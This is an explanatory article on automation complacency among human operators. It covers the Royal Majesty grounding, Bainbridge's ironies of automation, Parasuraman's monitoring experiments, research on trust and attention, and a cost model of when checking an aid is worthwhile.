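# Reliable automation, operator complacency and the first-failure effect

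## What it means to monitor automation, and how missed failures are measured

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who oversee a machine to check it less than they should, so that they miss its failures or notice them late. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have run experiments on it since the early 1990s. In several of these, complacency was worst among people whose automation almost always worked, especially at the first failure they encountered. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Some think people's attention drifts to other tasks, others think people are sensibly saving effort, and others doubt that the laboratory result holds for skilled professionals.

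### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were in a shipping lane about 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the error to the GPS receiver's antenna cable, which had separated from its connector within about an hour of departure. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading, speed and last known position. The autopilot steered by that estimate and no longer corrected for wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily west-southwest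 over the next day and a half.

The receiver signalled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in all, then showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It could also trigger a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag. The remaining safeguard was an alarm that sounded whenever the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also working by dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

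The crew had other means of finding out where they were. A Loran-C receiver, which fixes position from radio stations on shore, was working throughout as far as the investigators could tell. The depth sounder had an alarm, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. At the usual 3 metres, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about when and where he expected the one at the entrance to the lane, but did not confirm it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The officer who relieved him took no action when lookouts reported red lights to port. He told the captain he had seen the next buoy when he had not. A few minutes after the captain left the bridge, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the officer again did nothing. Throughout, the officers plotted the ship's position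 on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal its error.

The NTSB's finding of probable cause named the company's failure to train its officers and defects in the design of the bridge system, as well as "overreliance" on automation and the last officer's inaction. It is uncertain how much checking the officers did. The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the investigators concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two.

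### Why people end up watching for rare failures

Twelve years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described much of what went wrong on that bridge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants that run under automatic control. It argues that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. One of those tasks is watching for the machine's own failures, and Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to it. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that an alarm has to do it instead. But then somebody must notice when the alarm has stopped working, and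 operators will not closely watch a system that has run acceptably for a long time. She also doubted that making operators keep a log would help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", a remark that fits the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty very well.

Bainbridge also identifies a problem that would exist even if operators never got bored. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the computer processes more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

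Bainbridge also considered making failures more frequent to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because operators would then stop trusting the system. She suspected that the most successful automation, which people rarely have to correct, might need the most spending on training. In its manual, the manufacturer of the Royal Majesty's autopilot also warned of a navigator who "loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system", and proposed automating the supervision too as the next stage of development. Some thirty years after Bainbridge, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and concluded that reliability and speed had improved but the ironies she described remained.

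Her paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and its step from the classic vigilance studies to monitoring automation needs testing. People in those studies did nothing but watch for rare signals. A pilot or a ship's officer usually has several other tasks, and these may draw attention from the automation more than monotony does.

### Supervising a machine and taking its advice

Bainbridge's operators did what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does the work continuously and a person watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. A decision aid raises an alert, offers a diagnosis or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to the person. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research for the research organisation MITRE, reproduces a scale by Kaber and Endsley that includes both arrangements among its ten levels, from manual control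 to full automation. At the "decision support" level, the person and the computer both generate options and the person selects one. At the "supervisory control" level, the computer generates options, selects one and carries it out, and the person shares only in the monitoring.

Someone who supervises a machine is liable to omission errors, failing to act because the automation gave no prompt. Someone who takes advice from a machine is also liable to commission errors, following advice that is wrong. Many such errors come from automation bias, the habit of using an aid's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. In practice, the two roles can overlap. On the Royal Majesty, the officers were supervising an autopilot, and their failure to intervene while its alarm stayed quiet was an omission error. But the chief officer was also using the electronic map for advice when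 he accepted a radar target as the expected buoy because it matched the map.

### From incident reports to a definition of complacency

The word "complacency" came into this research from aviation. NASA started its Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976, under an agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration. The system takes confidential reports from anyone in the national aviation system, according to NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Early reports included silent failures. In one case that NASA published in 1976, radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control centre stopped for five minutes, and the warning that should have marked the display as frozen also failed, so the controllers' screens looked normal.

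The reporting system used complacency as one of its labels for causes. The definition, which Gawron quotes, was self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This is a weak label for incident files because an analyst who knows that a crew missed something can nearly always say the crew assumed too much, and the file seldom contains independent evidence of what the crew assumed.

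Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, asked in the title of a 1981 talk to the Flight Safety Foundation whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety. He called for experiments to settle what incident reports could not. The concept was hard to define. A passage from the talk, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, attributes complacency to experience, training and knowledge, which ought to prevent accidents. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, in an aviation-safety reference work, reports that critics still see the word as a "folk model", which replaces one broad term with another without breaking it down into more specific parts.

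In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias together and proposed the definition that most later work starts from. It requires that a person is monitoring an automated system, that the person checks it less often than some standard demands, and that the system's performance observably suffers as a result. A missed failure is therefore not enough to show complacency, because the person may have checked at the proper rate and happened to be looking elsewhere at the wrong moment. More awkwardly, the definition also excludes a person who hardly checks at all but whose machine never fails.

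Whether monitoring counts as adequate therefore depends largely on the standard applied. On the Royal Majesty there were several. A company circular required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, without specifying how. The captain asked for hourly plots, which the officers made. Ordinary seamanship calls for more than one source of position, and by that standard they fell far short. Some researchers instead calculate an optimal monitoring rate, which minimises the combined loss from checks and missed failures.

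### Terms that are easy to confuse

Reliability is the share of cases that the automation handles correctly, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which cases were counted. Suppose an aid scans 1,000 instrument readings, 10 of which show a fault, and flags 8 of the faults with no false alarms. It is right about 998 readings, so its reliability is 99.8 percent over all readings but 80 percent over the faults alone. A person deciding how closely to watch the aid would probably want the second figure.

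The constancy of an aid's reliability is separate from its average. An aid that gets 90 cases right in every block of 100 has the same average reliability as one that alternates between 100 and 80, but its failures are spread evenly across blocks instead of concentrated in every other one. Experimenters can therefore hold the average fixed and vary only the constancy. In the 1993 experiment that the NTSB cited in its analysis of the Royal Majesty, both varied. Some participants had automation with constant reliability, either high or low, while others had automation that alternated between the same two levels, so the groups also differed in average reliability.

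Trust and reliance can also differ. Trust is an attitude that people report when asked, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an output unchecked. Calibration is the match between a person's trust or checking and the machine's actual reliability, so it can be good for one and poor for the other. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students could hand a sorting task over to an aid that was right either 50 or 90 percent of the time. The proportion who used the aid did not fall after it failed. In a follow-on experiment, a third of the pilots kept using the automation throughout its period of failure. These findings concern reliance and don't show whether the participants still trusted the aid or merely found it less trouble to leave it on.

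The literature uses "first-failure effect" in two senses. The first is that people handle the first automation failure they meet worse than later ones, in that more of them miss it or they take longer to respond. The second is that trust may fall sharply after an early failure and recover slowly. A pilot described something like this second sense when he wrote to NASA's reporting system in 1976 about his ground-proximity alarm. The alarm had worked normally the vast majority of the time, but he thought a few malfunctions were enough to create "a very real doubt" about it. From here on, "first-failure effect" refers only to the first sense, and the second is called the fall in trust. People could even handle failures better as their trust falls, since a person whose trust has just collapsed may be unusually alert for the next fault.

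Deciding which failure is the first can be hard. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver had lost its satellites before June 1995, for a few minutes at a time, which the crew called "chopping". The officers had seen the letters SOL and DR before and knew what they meant. But the earlier losses usually set off the autopilot's alarm and made the radar map jump about, and the NTSB thought the crew had come to depend on the alarm instead of the letters. Wiener and Curry had described this reversal of primary and backup indicators in 1980. The June 1995 failure was apparently the ship's first loss of GPS that did not set off the alarm.

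### What researchers record

The most common measure is the detection rate, the share of automation failures that a person notices and reports or corrects. Response time, from the start of the failure to the person's reaction, adds some detail, but only for failures the person catches. Experimenters have to decide how to treat the misses, because leaving them out makes a group that missed many failures look better than it was. Detection rate and response time are both outcome measures, which help show whether performance suffered but don't directly measure how often the person checked the automation.

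To measure checking directly, some researchers track eye movements and record how often, and for how long, a person looks at the automated display. Others hide the relevant information behind a click or a key press and record how much of it a person opens before accepting the aid's output. Because the experimenter knows which items are needed to verify the output, they can compare fairly directly what the person checked with what they needed to check. Neither method shows what the person took in. The officers of the Royal Majesty read coordinates every hour from a screen that also showed SOL and DR, and an eye tracker would presumably have recorded many glances at the right instrument.

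Ratings are easier to collect. Participants may score their trust in the automation at intervals during a session, or fill in a questionnaire about their general attitude to machines beforehand. The best-known questionnaire, by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, has 20 items on topics such as whether cash machines save time. Gawron reports a study of 40 students by Prinzel and colleagues (2001) in which those who scored above the median did worse at monitoring an automated system. But they also did worse at a manual tracking task, and the scores correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses of attention (0.71). The questionnaire may therefore measure a general difficulty in concentrating as much as an attitude to automation.

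All measures of detection are limited by how rarely a reliable aid fails. If an aid is right in 99 cases out of 100 and a session has 100 cases, each participant meets one failure and either catches it or misses it. With 20 participants and a true detection rate of 50 percent, the margin of error on the group's score is about plus or minus 22 percentage points. To have the conventional 80 percent chance of telling a detection rate of 50 percent from one of 70 percent, an experiment needs roughly 93 people in each group. Adding failures yields more data per person, but it lowers the reliability under study, and after the first failure participants know that the machine can fail. Longer sessions help only a little. Prinzel and colleagues ran two 40-minute sessions, while the Royal Majesty's GPS had, by the NTSB's account, proved reliable over three and a half years. The only way to get more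 data on the first-failure effect is to recruit more people, because each person can meet a first failure only once.

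## The view that reliable automation draws attention away from itself

In the early 1990s the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh argued that people who oversee automation miss its failures mainly because they have too many tasks to attend to at once, not because watching is monotonous. When a machine handles one task well, people shift their attention from it to the tasks they still do by hand. The shift does no harm as long as the machine keeps working, and it becomes a habit.

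### How the habit forms

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out the mature version of this view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. This claim is fairly bold because it implies that someone with only the automation to watch should watch it well, at least for the length of a normal experiment. Bainbridge would have expected that person to start failing within about half an hour.

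Parasuraman and Manzey also try to explain why the shift lasts. Each time a person neglects the machine and nothing goes wrong, they become a little readier to neglect it again, a process psychologists call learned carelessness. A failure lowers the person's trust and brings their attention back, but only if they notice it. Suppose a machine catches 55 of every 100 malfunctions and its user notices a third of the 45 it misses. The user will know of only 15 failures and may think the machine much better than it is.

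Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had a further reason to worry about machines that behave consistently. Gawron notes that they tied the idea behind their complacency questionnaire to "premature cognitive commitment", the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for an opinion that someone forms on first encountering something and does not revisit. A machine that always performs the same way gives its user little reason to revisit that opinion. If this is right, consistency could matter more than high average reliability.

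Incident reports lend the view some support from outside the laboratory. Gawron describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of how crews lost track of their situation in 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992, drawn from NASA's reporting system. The biggest problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted the crew. Gawron's example is the Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami on December 29, 1972, while its crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. Jones and Endsley counted over-reliance on automation as a separate and less frequent reason. Parasuraman and Manzey would presumably reply that distraction and over-reliance go together, since a crew is more likely to gather round a faulty light if they believe the autopilot is flying the aircraft.

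### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the idea with 40 people using a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did two tasks by hand. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to hold a drifting marker on a target, and in the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to keep the tanks at the right level. In the third task, an automated routine watched a set of engine gauges for malfunctions, and participants were supposed to notice and respond to any it missed. They completed four 30-minute sessions of three 10-minute blocks each.

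Reliability in this experiment means the share of engine malfunctions that the routine caught. For some participants, reliability stayed constant at either about 88 percent or a little over half. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes.

People detected 33 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 percent when its reliability varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes of using the automation.

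Participants' performance depended on whether the routine's reliability was constant rather than on how high it was. Those with constant reliability did badly whether their routine caught nearly all the malfunctions or missed almost half of them. The alternating routine had an average reliability between those two levels, so the average cannot explain why its users did much better than both groups. In this experiment, then, "reliable" automation means automation that performs predictably, even if it performs badly. Later experiments bear more directly on whether people also miss more malfunctions as the level of reliability rises.

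The same group compared these results with fully manual work in a US Navy progress report edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*. People detected over 75 percent of engine malfunctions when they did all three tasks themselves, but only about 32 percent of the malfunctions the routine missed when it took over the gauges. Pilots showed the same pattern with a smaller drop. On these figures, people with variable automation watched their gauges about as well as people with no automation, although the comparison is loose because people working by hand have many more malfunctions to deal with.

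A second experiment in the 1993 paper removed the tracking and fuel tasks and left participants with only the gauges. They caught nearly all the failures, whether reliability was constant or variable. This is probably the best evidence for the view. It shows that participants could read the gauges, see the malfunctions and understand the task, so they missed failures in the first experiment because they lacked attention to spare.

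The 1993 result shows that competition between tasks is enough to produce poor monitoring under these conditions, even without monotony. It does not refute Bainbridge, however. The automated routine missed at least one malfunction in eight, so participants had something to find every few minutes. A person who sits for hours in front of a machine that almost never fails might still lose concentration with no competing task.

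### Moving the gauges to where people look

A critic could say that people may have missed stray gauges because of where the gauges were, not because of complacency. The gauges were at the edge of the screen, while the tracking task kept people looking at the middle.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the automated gauges to the centre and ran the simulation again. Six participants had automation that caught 87.5 percent of malfunctions throughout, and another six had automation that alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent. Out of every 16 malfunctions, the automation left two for the person to catch at the higher level and seven at the lower. Monitoring was again poor when reliability was constant but not when it varied. Twelve people is a very small sample, but the experiment found the same difference as the earlier one, which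 is more informative than a null result would have been.

In the same year, Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the tracking display itself, so anyone looking at the tracking target was also looking at the gauges. People with constant-reliability automation still missed failures. The distance between the displays therefore can't be the whole explanation. If attention is moving away from the automated task, it must be able to do so without the eyes moving.

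One result fits the attention view less well. If people shift attention from the gauges to tracking and fuel management, they should get better at those two tasks, but Singh and colleagues looked for such a trade-off and found no evidence of one. They reported this partly to show that participants had not simply chosen to favour the other tasks, but it leaves open where the attention went. With six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Extra attention may also do little for a tracking task that people already perform about as well as they can. Or people with steady automation may have just put in less effort overall, without redirecting their attention to anything in particular. The data do not exclude this last possibility, which would require some change to the theory.

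### Looking but not seeing

Research outside automation has firmly established that people can look straight at something and fail to notice it. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked viewers to count the passes in a film of people playing with a basketball. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the middle of the game. People generally become aware of something in view only if they attend to it, and a demanding task can use up the attention they would need. Human-factors researchers call this failure "looking but not seeing".

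In complacency research, the idea explains how people can miss a failure on a gauge they are looking directly at. It also explains a finding from Manzey's laboratory, where participants had to open hidden readings to check an aid's diagnosis. Some participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They had opened the readings without taking them in, much as Bainbridge suspected operators do when they write down numbers.

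In other failures, operators literally look less at their displays. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose more of their own routes. An automated aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were on course to come too close. When the aid worked, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. The experimenters then made the aid miss a conflict. Controllers were better at detecting this conflict without the aid than with it, and eye tracking showed that those who missed it had looked at the radar display less. The eye tracking supports the attention view directly, which a detection rate cannot do, but the evidence comes from a single conflict that the aid missed.

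Studies of drivers have been less consistent. Cars with partial automation steer and keep their distance, but the driver must still watch the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior, and engagement*, gathered 41 studies with 1,482 participants. They noted that some earlier work had found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on, while other work had failed to reproduce it. Unlike the participants in the flight simulation, drivers are not given a joystick task. Whatever they find to do competes with the road for their attention, and this will vary from study to study. The attention view would therefore predict inconsistent results, but a rival view could also predict them.

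The attention view risks explaining every result unless something other than the missed failure shows that attention was elsewhere. If people who miss a failure have looked at the display less often, supporters can say that attention moved away with the eyes, and if they have looked just as often, that they looked without seeing. The strongest independent evidence is still the second experiment of 1993, in which the misses largely disappeared when the experimenters removed the competing tasks.

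### Learning not to respond

For several years the attention view was mostly a verbal description. Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky gave a more mechanical account in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000). A connectionist model is a network of simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Some units stand for what a person perceives and others for what the person does. The network learns without explicit rules, by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units after each event.

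On this view, operators learn not to respond. When a person monitors the gauges without automation, they press a key whenever a gauge strays, and each correct press strengthens the connection between the stray gauge and the key press. Once the automation takes over, gauges still stray occasionally, but the machine corrects them before the person has to act. Doing nothing is now the right response, so the connection between a stray gauge and doing nothing grows stronger. When the machine then misses a malfunction, the person sees the stray gauge but is more inclined to leave it alone than to press the key.

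A single connection, much simpler than the full model, can show the principle. Let *s* be the strength of the tendency to respond to a stray gauge, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each malfunction, *s* moves a tenth of the way towards a target *t*, becoming *s* + 0.1 × (*t* − *s*). The target is 1 if the person dealt with the malfunction and 0 if the machine did. Suppose a person with some manual practice starts at 0.80. After the machine handles ten malfunctions in a row, *s* falls to 0.28. If the person handles the next ten, it rises to 0.75. After the machine handles another ten, it falls to 0.26.

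This arithmetic shows why a short spell of manual work should help. While the automation is running, it handles most malfunctions before the person does, so the person has hardly any chance to relearn the response. When it is turned off, doing nothing becomes the wrong response again, and the old connection between malfunction and response recovers quickly. The recovery is temporary because the connection starts to weaken again as soon as the automation is turned back on.

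The single connection cannot explain the main result of 1993, that people whose machine alternated between high and low reliability did far better than those whose machine was constantly good or constantly poor. Under this rule, the alternating machine should leave a tendency to respond somewhere between the levels left by the other two. A model must also account for the effect of change itself. Farrell and Lewandowsky's full network reproduces the effect of variable reliability, along with the basic complacency effect, the effect of task complexity and the benefit of intermittently returning control.

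Fitting all of these with one model is an achievement, but Farrell and Lewandowsky already knew the results it had to match, including the benefit of manual control, which Parasuraman's group had been reporting since the early 1990s. The model shows that a fairly simple learning process could produce complacency, but not that people actually go through this process. Learning not to respond is also not quite the same as attending to something else, since a person who has learned not to respond might still see the stray gauge perfectly well.

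### Giving the task back for ten minutes

The experiments on manual control matter in practice whichever mechanism is right. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people do the usual three tasks over three 30-minute sessions, with the engine gauges automated. In the middle of the second session, the researchers gave the gauges back to one group for 10 minutes and then turned the automation on again. A second group got the gauges back only if they had been monitoring poorly. A control group kept the automation throughout.

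An earlier account of this work, in the report Morrison edited, gives figures for 18 nonpilots. In the first 40 minutes, all three groups detected about 35 percent of automation failures. After the manual block, the two groups that could get the gauges back detected about 62 percent on average. A related experiment in the same report set the threshold for poor monitoring at 57 percent. In the first block after the automation returned, the groups that could get the gauges back detected about 60 percent of failures, compared with roughly 30 percent for the control group.

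Comparing the two ways of returning control helps to rule out regression to the mean. If the experimenters intervene only with people who have just done badly, some will improve anyway, because their poor performance was partly bad luck. But the group in which everyone took over the gauges, however well they had been doing, improved by about the same amount.

The benefit faded over the following blocks, as a learning account would predict. To see whether it could last, the group ran another experiment with twelve 10-minute blocks and returned the gauges to participants in the fifth and eighth. Detection improved after each return, and overall it stayed above its level before the first one. Participants spent 20 of the 120 minutes doing a job that the machine could have done. Parasuraman and his colleagues suggested that a designer could decide what level of monitoring was acceptable and then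 set the schedule to match, with more frequent returns for a higher standard.

Constant handovers between manual and automatic control would probably cause problems of their own. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, either the participant or the computer switched the tracking task between the two modes three to ten times in a 20-minute session. Performance got worse as the number of switches went up, according to a preliminary analysis, and the decline seemed smaller when participants controlled the switching. This was a different task, so the result does not show how often a person could usefully take over the gauges.

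The reason a manual block works is less clear. In the connectionist account, people relearn a response. Parasuraman's group attributed the benefit to involvement, and suggested that it fades as people become less involved in the automated task. But ten minutes at the gauges also teaches people how often engines malfunction, which they may have underestimated while the automation handled most of the malfunctions. An experimenter who hands back one task out of three also hints fairly strongly that it deserves more attention. An experiment could separate some of these explanations by giving people a manual block in which nothing went wrong, because they would be just as involved but would have no malfunctions to respond to or learn from.

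### Whether trust moves attention

The claim about trust is the weakest part of the account. Parasuraman and his colleagues supposed that steady performance raises people's trust in a machine and that people who trust it look at it less. Both claims are plausible, but the 1993 experiment established neither, because it varied the machine's performance and measured how well people detected failures. Bagheri and Jamieson made this criticism in 2004, when they reused the 1993 design and added trust ratings and eye tracking. They argued that researchers cannot infer misplaced trust from missed failures alone, and need to examine what people believe about the machine and how they monitor it.

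In another experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson found that participants were more prone to complacency when nobody had explained why the aid behaved as it did. An explanation may help by lowering trust in general. But it may also tell people when to be careful, so that they can trust the aid most of the time and still check it at the right moments. If so, a single rating of trust would be a poor guide to how well someone monitors.

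*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation by Bailey (2004), provides the most direct evidence for a link between trust and poorer monitoring. In two studies, people watched a simulated aviation display for failures while flying by hand. Their trust increased with the reliability of the automation, and as trust increased, monitoring got worse. People who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were poorer monitors overall. But the complexity of the monitoring task was also among the most important influences on performance. People did worse on more demanding displays and continued to get worse with experience, which fits competition for attention better than an explanation based on trust alone.

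Bailey's studies measured how well people monitored, while Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, measured where people looked. They combined three experiments and divided trust into performance-based trust (how well the machine does its job), process-based trust (how it works) and purpose-based trust (what its designers meant it to do). People with higher performance-based trust looked at the automated monitoring task less often, but Sato and colleagues found no such relationship for the other two kinds. This roughly fits the attention view, which holds that a machine's record of good performance leads people to neglect it. However, three experiments from one research group are limited evidence.

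The larger problem is that these are correlations, and they have at least two other explanations. The machine's reliability could raise trust and reduce checking separately, without trust affecting how often people check. Or checking less could raise trust, because someone who rarely looks at a machine will miss many of its failures and so have good reason to rate it highly. To show that trust reduces checking, an experimenter would have to change people's trust while keeping the machine's behaviour the same, for instance by telling them different things about its past record, and then see whether their eye movements changed.

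Yamani, in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, reports an experiment that comes closer to the mechanism, but its result does not fit the theory well. Participants used an aid that was either perfect or 70 percent reliable, and the imperfect versions were biased towards either false alarms or misses. Yamani distinguishes two kinds of dependence on the aid: agreeing with it when it gives a signal, as when people leave a building because the smoke detector has gone off, and agreeing with it when it gives none, as when they stay because the detector is quiet. Statistically, trust accounted for part of the effect of the aid's errors on the first kind but not on the second. But complacency mostly involves the second kind. Both the participants in 1993 and the officers on the Royal Majesty failed to act because the automation had not reacted.

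An error rate of 30 percent is also unrealistically high, as Yamani acknowledges, and people may think about a machine that fails so often quite differently from one they have hardly ever seen fail.

Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people through three sessions of a tracking task and a monitoring task, with a signalling system that was 70 percent reliable. The experimenters described the system to some participants as automation and to others as an autonomous agent, and made the tracking task harder for some than for others. Over the sessions, performance-based trust rose, the two other kinds of trust did not, and people looked at the monitoring task less, whichever description they had heard. Practice could have produced both trends, because people who get used to a display may need fewer glances to read it. Sato and colleagues, who do not describe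 the change as complacency, suggest that repeated experience of the system can help people match their trust to what it can do, which would make it reasonable for them to look less often.

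## The view that checking less is a rational response to reliability

People who check a machine less often after learning that it is reliable may be acting rationally. In 2000 the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this possibility as an objection to complacency research as a whole. Someone monitoring several instruments can look at only one at a time, so checking a machine that is working properly takes attention away from the others. A reliable machine should therefore be checked less often than an unreliable one, and even someone who divides their attention sensibly will miss some failures. On this view, a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person checked the machine less often than an ideal observer would have.

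### What a missed failure can prove

When Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment in the standard flight simulation, a malfunction that the automation had missed stayed on the screen for 10 seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds, and took in everything they saw, would catch a third of these malfunctions. Parasuraman's group had found the same detection rate among people with constant-reliability automation. But the rate doesn't show whether 30 seconds was too long to look away, because that depends on how much attention the other tasks required and how serious the consequences of missing a malfunction would be.

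In 2003, Moray called operators complacent if they sample a source less often than is optimal, sceptical if they sample it more often, and "eutactic" if they sample it at about the optimal rate. Scepticism is also a mistake, because someone who keeps re-checking a reliable machine neglects other tasks. Most complacency experiments could hardly detect it, since they score people on the failures they miss and would give a compulsive checker a perfect score.

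Parasuraman and Manzey conceded part of the argument in 2010, when they counted operators as complacent only if they checked less than some standard required. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacent" on moral grounds. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they wrote, in a passage that Aerossurance quotes, and they thought the fault might instead lie in poor system design. Innes-Jones argues similarly in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents* (2012), a paper for safety engineers. She describes reduced monitoring of a reliable system as a calculated decision, with the operator weighing a lighter workload against the risk of a failure.

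### How often an ideal observer looks

The ideal observer comes from the work of John Senders, who asked in the 1960s how often a person must look at a moving pointer to keep track of it. He borrowed a theorem from communications engineering. Reconstructing a signal from separate samples requires at least two samples per cycle of the signal's fastest component. A person must therefore look every 10 seconds at a pointer whose fastest full swing takes 20 seconds, and every second at one whose fastest full swing takes 2 seconds. Engineers call the frequency of the fastest component the signal's bandwidth.

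Senders had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of looks per second at a dial rose almost linearly with its bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44, fairly close to the 2 that the theorem requires. With six dials and five high school students, the slope fell to 0.61, because the students looked at the slow dials more often than necessary and not often enough at the fast ones. One explanation is that they forgot where the slow pointers had been.

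Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. Their results closely resembled those of Senders, but they could also compare each look with the pointers' angle and speed at the time. The students' chance of looking at a dial depended on both, so they did not look at fixed intervals. Their looking rates were closer to the theoretical ones when the fast dials were in the middle of the display than when they were at its outer edges, which suggests that the effort of moving the eyes also matters.

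Bandwidth alone doesn't account for consequences, since a slowly changing dial may be the one that warns of an engine fire. Jaime Carbonell included consequences by modelling instruments as a queue for the operator's attention. The risk of ignoring an instrument is the harm that would result from its going out of limits multiplied by the probability that it has done so, which grows with the time since the last look. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied supervisory control, asked in 1970 how often a supervisor should sample a system if each sample carries a penalty and the information goes out of date. A later model by Christopher Wickens and colleagues uses four influences to predict where people look: how much an instrument stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how often it changes and how much its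 changes matter.

It is harder to show that people do consider what they gain or lose by checking. In an early study of 40 pilots landing aircraft, Paul Fitts and colleagues treated frequent looks at an instrument as a sign that it was important. Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked at those instruments simply because their pointers moved fast. Eisma and colleagues describe three experiments by Fleetwood, in which people could earn different numbers of points for different dials and sometimes had to wait before a dial appeared. Both the points and the delay affected how long people looked at each dial. These results fit the rational view, but each experiment had only five participants.

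### When a check is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a person who receives an aid's output case by case and can check each output before using it. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss on each case is *p* × *L*. With a check, the person always pays *c*, and still loses *L* if the output is wrong and the check fails to reveal it. Checking is therefore cheaper when

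*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. The rule assumes that a check never raises a false alarm and that fixing an error adds no loss once the person has found it.

Suppose a check reveals 97 percent of errors, a missed error causes a loss of 100 and a check causes a loss of 5. The person should check whenever *p*, the probability that the aid is wrong, is above 5/97, or about 5.2 percent. If the aid is wrong in 12 percent of cases, a check prevents an average loss of 11.64, more than twice the loss from checking. If the aid is wrong in 1 percent of cases, a check prevents an average loss of only 0.97, so the person should accept the output unchecked.

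This person catches 97 percent of the worse aid's errors and none of the better aid's, which would alarm an experimenter who recorded only detection rates. But their average cost per case is 1 with the better aid and 5.36 with the worse one, even though more of the better aid's errors get through. Checking the better aid every time would improve their detection rate but raise their average cost to 5.03.

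The economists Bartosz Maćkowiak and Mirko Wiederholt reached a similar result about crises in *Inattention to rare events* (2015), a European Central Bank working paper. According to a summary by the research site Macrosynergy, they concluded that decision makers with limited attention will prepare for a rare event only if the loss from being unprepared is more than inversely proportional to the event's probability. Similarly, under the checking rule, if errors become half as common, each one must do twice as much damage to justify the same check.

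### After a run of clean cases

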